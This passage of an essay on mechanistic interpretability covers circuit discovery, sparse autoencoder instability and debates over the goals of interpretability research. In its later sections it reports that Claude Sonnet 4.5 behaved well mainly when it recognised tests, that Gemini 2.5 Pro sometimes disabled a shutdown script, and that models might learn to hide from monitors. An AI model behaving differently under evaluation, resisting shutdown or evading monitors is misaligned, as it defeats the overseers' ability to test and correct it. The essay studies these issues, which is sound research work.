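The method relies on knowing which components don't matter, so researchers have to find a circuit first. It could also treat networks as different when most people would say they run the same algorithm. The hand-built parity networks from earlier all count ones, but one stores the share of ones and another stores a nonlinear function of the count. No linear map converts one into the other for all strings. Sun and Toneva prove upper and lower bounds that relate similar activations to equivalent interpretations,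 but the upper bound becomes loose when an interpretation leaves out most of the detail.

### Finding circuits is hard in the worst case

Checking every possible circuit is infeasible even in a small network, because 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, for many versions of the problem of finding circuits, no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP.

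In one version of the problem, the task is to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the same output as the whole feed-forward network on a single input. This problem is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still. The problem remains hard even if the number of layers is limited or the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest one. Counting the circuits that match is also hard, so researchers usually can't find out how many other circuits would pass the same test as theirs.

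These are worst-case results, so practical methods can still work. Trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Researchers can also translate the single-input version into a standard logic problem, for which good solvers exist.

The most important reason is that practical methods solve an easier problem. Suppose a researcher deletes neurons one at a time until the network's output changes. The circuit that remained just before the last deletion still works, and it contains at least one neuron it needs. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal and prove that finding one takes only polynomial time. A popular automated method works similarly, removing each component that has little effect.

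A quasi-minimal circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, and it may fail on untested inputs. Deleting the neurons in a different order can also produce a different circuit, so the shortcut that makes the search feasible is one source of competing explanations.

### Which explanations should researchers accept?

Preferring the simplest explanation helps rule out lookup tables, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that it can always decide between explanations. In their experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation, and they see little reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

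Researchers can narrow down the candidates better by using different kinds of tests. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend asking separately whether information is present, whether the network uses it, what role a component plays and how the roles fit together. For example, the supposed carry variable in Llama passed an interchange test but looked doubtful after an ablation. Extra tests help most when researchers have two candidates and can find a prediction on which the candidates differ, as with the clock and pizza procedures for modular addition. The tests can't rule out an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

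Others would accept more than one explanation. Philosophers have long argued that almost any physical object can count as running almost any computation if any mapping is allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the theorem about unrestricted maps as a modern version of this argument. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm for which such a map exists, because the map lets someone control the network's output in the algorithm's terms.

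But Geiger and colleagues don't think every implementation explains much. They imagine a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as "both pairs match". If the child does this by comparing the results of two comparisons, the same procedure should work when arrows replace some of the pictures. A good explanation makes predictions like this about new inputs, and ideally about the effects of more training. By this standard, a map that fails on new names explains very little, even if it is perfect on the old ones.

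Some rival explanations may also be true together. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with forces or with energies and get the same predictions. In all 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit, the first layer distinguishes 11 from the other strings and 00 from the other strings, so a researcher can assert that much without choosing among them. That claim is also compatible with saying that the neurons track the number of ones, which describes the same activations in more detail. But the claims that the network counts and that it keeps a running bit imply different intermediate values on longer strings, so accepting both would hide a disagreement.

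### Features also change between training runs

The dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn are not unique either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

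Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each, and counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so their figures of 30% and 75% are not directly comparable.

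The unstable features were active less often and mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space.

Features that are stable across runs may not be the variables the network itself uses. For example, if two bits always match in the data, every run may merge them into one feature.

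Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for algorithmic claims than for claims about single features. If a direction tracks the number of ones and changing it changes the answer, both facts remain true even if another autoencoder finds different directions. An algorithmic claim usually rules out alternatives. For example, a network that adds up all the bits at once does not keep a running parity. If both procedures would pass the same tests, those tests don't support choosing one. The claim that a dictionary contains *the* features of a model also rules out alternatives, however, so differences between training runs are direct evidence against it.

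Algorithmic claims can also be more stable than claims about components. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even though the attention heads and other components that carried it out changed.

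## Should interpretability look for algorithms or for features?

Ideally, researchers would find both. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compared interpretability with reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The network's parameters correspond to the program, and its architecture to the machine that runs it. Reconstructing a program requires finding out what its variables hold and what it does with them, which in a network means finding the features and the algorithm. Complete reconstructions are still rare, even for small networks, so researchers disagree about which of the two to pursue and how complete an explanation has to be.

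### Explanation as compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. In their view, people understand a set of observations if they have a shorter description that lets them reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For example, a pendulum's equation and starting conditions can replace a long table of its positions. Similarly, the rule "count the ones and test whether the count is odd" can replace a table of the parities of all 1,048,576 20-bit strings, and it also works for longer strings. But compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

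A network does well on new inputs only if it has learned regularities from its training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to reveal the internal structure that captures those regularities. They contrast such explanations with an oracle, which makes predictions without explaining them. People can trust an oracle only for external reasons, such as its track record, which is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of questions. Someone who knows the steps behind a prediction can check whether those steps would still work on such questions.

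This argument depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if this conjecture is false. They accept that some networks memorize answers or rely on faulty heuristics, and an accurate explanation of such a network could be almost as long as a list of its answers.

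Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives more practical reasons for trying to understand networks completely. Programmers who add print statements to faulty code learn little from each experiment, whereas a debugger can quickly show them that several of their assumptions were wrong. Looking inside a model could similarly answer questions that its behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is secretly working against its developers. Gao also expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to look very different from current models, so developers need to know why a safety method works in order to predict when it will stop working.

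Gao cites the task with the two names as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers traced GPT-2's behaviour on this task to more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't try to explain the feed-forward layers. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is uneven, however, because they use sparse models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that the methods can be extended to existing models. He adds that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are usually much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

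### How much would someone have to know?

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible, because models contain more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Researchers could instead look up only the details relevant to a particular question, but to be certain of the answer, they would need to show that nothing else in the network invalidates it. The commenter thinks that even a well-supported answer without a proof is hard to get, partly because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have disabled. Once researchers settle for that kind of answer, the commenter sees little difference between this approach and less ambitious ones.

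Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in neuroscience. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their singing, but after permanent damage to the region, their singing recovers. An intervention therefore measures how the whole system responds as well as the role of the targeted part.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a related argument about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, about a billion times more than a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a much simpler model. Shorter explanations also tend to leave out unusual cases, which often carry the risks.

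A network's size doesn't by itself rule out a short explanation, because a network with millions of weights could compute parity by counting. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, because even for ARC's network with ten weights, the basic algorithm was simple and most of the difficulty was in explaining how often it fails.

The commentary also says that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". One of its examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most affected a network's output. The maps from one method barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In another example, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried a different dataset.

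In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts replies that interpretability has often led to improvements. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for some language models. These examples mostly concern performance, so they show that the research has been useful but not that it makes AI safer. The commentary also predates some of the best evidence for general procedures in large models, such as the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines.

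### Finding what nobody was looking for

Feature-level methods have an advantage when researchers don't yet have a hypothesis. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering, but they still value sparse autoencoders for discovering unexpected things. For example, researchers used them to find that language models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. An interchange intervention couldn't have started this search because it needs a candidate algorithm.

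The DeepMind team thinks that once researchers know what they are looking for, they are usually better off building a dataset to find it. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognizing when it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts.

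The researchers understood very little about how the model reached its decisions, so the example supports the view that partial knowledge can be enough. But the DeepMind team warns that it is hard to check whether such an intervention reveals hidden behaviour or causes it as a side effect. Sparse autoencoders also did no better than the single pair of prompts. The two main advantages of features therefore come from different methods. Learned dictionaries can suggest hypotheses, while simpler directions and probes often work at least as well as dictionaries for monitoring and control.

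The AI Frontiers commentary also favours working with representations, despite its scepticism about mechanisms. It recommends representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. Meteorologists similarly study weather patterns without following every molecule. But this analogy supports high-level explanations in general, which can include algorithms.

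Both kinds of explanation can also be false discoveries. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues cite similar cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend stating how uncertain an explanation is and testing it against explicit alternatives.

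### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024, Lewis Smith, who later co-wrote DeepMind's post, separated two claims about features in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak claim is that networks represent some or many features as directions, and the strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one speculative.

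Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often also assume that each direction has one meaning people can understand on its own. If this and the strong claim were both true, a large enough list of features would completely describe a model, and researchers could check the list for anything dangerous, a plan called enumerative safety.

Smith doubts both assumptions. A program often has a variable that counts how many times it has repeated a step, and this variable may not correspond to anything in the input or output. The hand-built network that computes parity with a running bit has a similar variable at each position, which records whether the position is finished. Its value depends on the position and the layer but not on the bits in the string. A researcher who looked for the strings that activate it most would learn nothing, but someone who knows the procedure can easily understand it.

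A longer list of features can also be a worse explanation. Smith mentions a story by Borges about a man who gives every number its own name and cannot see why this is the opposite of a number system. An explanation of parity that lists separate features for "exactly three ones", "exactly four ones" and so on would have the same problem.

Smith's other objection is that a network can have knowledge without storing it as a feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program might choose a move because it searched 200 moves ahead and found better positions. Its preference comes from the whole search, and the program may not represent the reason anywhere. Similarly, bacteria behave as if they were trying to reproduce as much as possible, without representing this goal anywhere.

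These examples show that the strong claim could be false, but not how often it fails in language models. The Othello network seems to be a mixed case, since it represents the board explicitly but has no explicit general rule for computing it. Smith points out that if the strong claim were true, large enough sparse autoencoders should find the same features, and he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Later work found that dictionaries differ between training runs, which is another reason to doubt the claim.

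### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The DeepMind team now wants to judge all interpretability research, including ambitious reverse engineering, by its results on proxy tasks. A proxy task is something researchers can measure today that tracks progress towards a larger goal. For example, a researcher who wants to stop future models from behaving differently in tests could try to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, because it was never clear what a slightly smaller error meant for understanding a model.

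The team also recommends trying simple methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at features or algorithms.

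Critics worry that this approach will stop researchers from trying to understand models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that interpretability methods take a lot of resources and have to compete with methods that take fewer and ignore a model's internals. The research that survives is the research that wins these comparisons, which isn't necessarily the research that produces understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's post adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used.

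The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should do curiosity-driven research, though its members disagree about how much. They expect researchers to do too much of it rather than too little, because many find it the most appealing kind of work. They also reply that understanding can itself be a proxy task. For example, in one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who hadn't been told the goal tried to discover it.

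### What are the parts of a computation?

Both approaches assume that researchers can divide a network into meaningful parts. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026) argued that the field lacks a clear account of what these parts are. Its author had been thinking of learned circuits as competing during training, somewhat like organisms under natural selection. But the theory's predictions depend heavily on what counts as one circuit, and the obvious definitions seemed inconsistent, so the author came to see defining a circuit as the main problem.

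As a partial solution, the essay suggests looking for parts of the network that training selects together. This could group parts by their shared history even if they don't look related. But the author calls the proposal incomplete, and it doesn't yet give researchers a definition they can apply.

Others have proposed more specific units. Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and the circuits they form, instead of first extracting a list of features. Lee Sharkey proposes splitting up the weights to find computational mechanisms (interview in Filan (2025), *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*). Hu and colleagues would treat any choice of unit as a hypothesis. For example, if a single neuron seems to represent something, they would have researchers check whether the other neurons also contain that information.

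The choice of unit affects how long an explanation is. For example, a list of interactions between features can make one simple rotation look like a hundred special cases, an effect called the complexity tax. Researchers who claim that a network has no compact algorithm may therefore only have described it in the wrong units.

### What would each position count as success?

| Position | Success |
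|---|---|
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | an explanation whose steps closely match the model's activations, layer by layer |
| Gao | explanations that can replace parts of a model's calculation without making it perform worse |
| Google DeepMind's team | progress on a measurable task that matters for safety |
| The AI Frontiers commentary | models that demonstrably meet safety objectives, with or without an account of their mechanisms |

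Gao admits that no existing method scores above zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He suggests, for example, replacing a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its description. Tigges and colleagues have since done a similar test on neurons, with partial success.

The same result can do well by one of these standards and poorly by another. A perfect account of a small parity network would satisfy Ayonrinde and Jaburi, but the DeepMind team would see little value in it unless it led to a method that worked on larger models. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, was useful but didn't explain how the model decides what to do.

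### Predicting failure on longer inputs

An algorithmic explanation has a clear advantage here because it can cover inputs that nobody has tested. But researchers can't predict a network's failures from the algorithm alone. "Count the ones and test whether the count is odd" is correct for strings of any length, so they also need to know how precisely the network carries out each step. In Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network, for example, a slightly wrong weight would cause errors only on long strings. Predicting those errors requires knowing the procedure and measuring the quantity it uses.

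The DeepMind team's advice to try simple methods first also applies, since it is usually easy to run a parity network on longer strings and count its mistakes. An explanation is more valuable when testing is impractical, for example because the inputs are too long or nobody has thought of the situation in which the network fails.

### Detecting a dangerous concept in use

A reliable feature or probe can be enough for monitoring. If a monitor detects that a model is thinking about how to deceive a user, people can intervene without knowing how the model would have carried out the deception.

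A summary of Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would already help, in combination with other safety methods. If all concepts were used equally often, a monitor that did this would catch about 81% of their uses. But a dangerous concept might be among the 10% that the monitor never detects.

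Representing a concept is also different from acting on it. A model summarizing a crime novel has to represent deception, but it isn't deceiving anyone. And if Smith is right about tacit representation, a model could pursue a harmful goal without having a feature for it.

Training a model on a monitor's warnings may also teach it to hide what the monitor detects. One commenter on Gao's post expects ambitious interpretability to be more robust to this, because researchers who understand the cause of a problem can correct it directly. This seems plausible, but it requires an explanation detailed enough to find the cause.

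### Certifying that a behaviour cannot occur

Certification is the hardest of the three tasks, because one overlooked mechanism can make the certificate wrong. A list of features is not enough by itself, because even if "deception" isn't on the list, the model may have a feature for it that the method missed, or it may deceive people without one. Smith therefore thinks looking for features is much better suited to finding examples of worrying behaviour than to ruling it out.

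An algorithmic explanation can support a proof, as it did for some of the small permutation networks. But the proof has to cover everything in the network that could affect the answer. ARC's researchers haven't managed to explain the accuracy of a network with 432 parameters, so certifying a language model this way is far beyond current methods.

Nanda, who led the work to reverse-engineer modular addition, said in the same interview that he doesn't see "a realistic world" in which interpretability provides such guarantees. Gao doesn't promise them either. He thinks full understanding might be impossible, but that the potential benefits are large enough to justify trying.

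### Disagreements about goals and facts

Some of the disagreement is about goals. The DeepMind team wants its research to pay off within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. A researcher who mainly wants a scientific theory of neural networks could reasonably choose different projects, even if they agreed with the team about what every experiment showed. People also differ in how much risk reduction they would accept as enough. A monitor that catches most dangerous behaviour is valuable to someone who plans to combine it with other safety methods, but not to someone who needs a guarantee.

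Other disagreements are factual. For instance, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism is a claim about the algorithms that networks learn, and the strong feature hypothesis is a claim about how networks represent information. Researchers could find evidence against either, even if they can't yet test it conclusively.

Gao and the DeepMind team also disagree about which discoveries will remain useful. Gao expects AGI to be very different from today's models and sees this as a reason to look for deeper principles. The DeepMind team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. It also worries that findings from very small models won't carry over to larger ones. Gao hopes that fully understanding a model the size of GPT-1 would show researchers how to make GPT-2 interpretable, and so on to larger models, a prediction researchers can test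 one model at a time.
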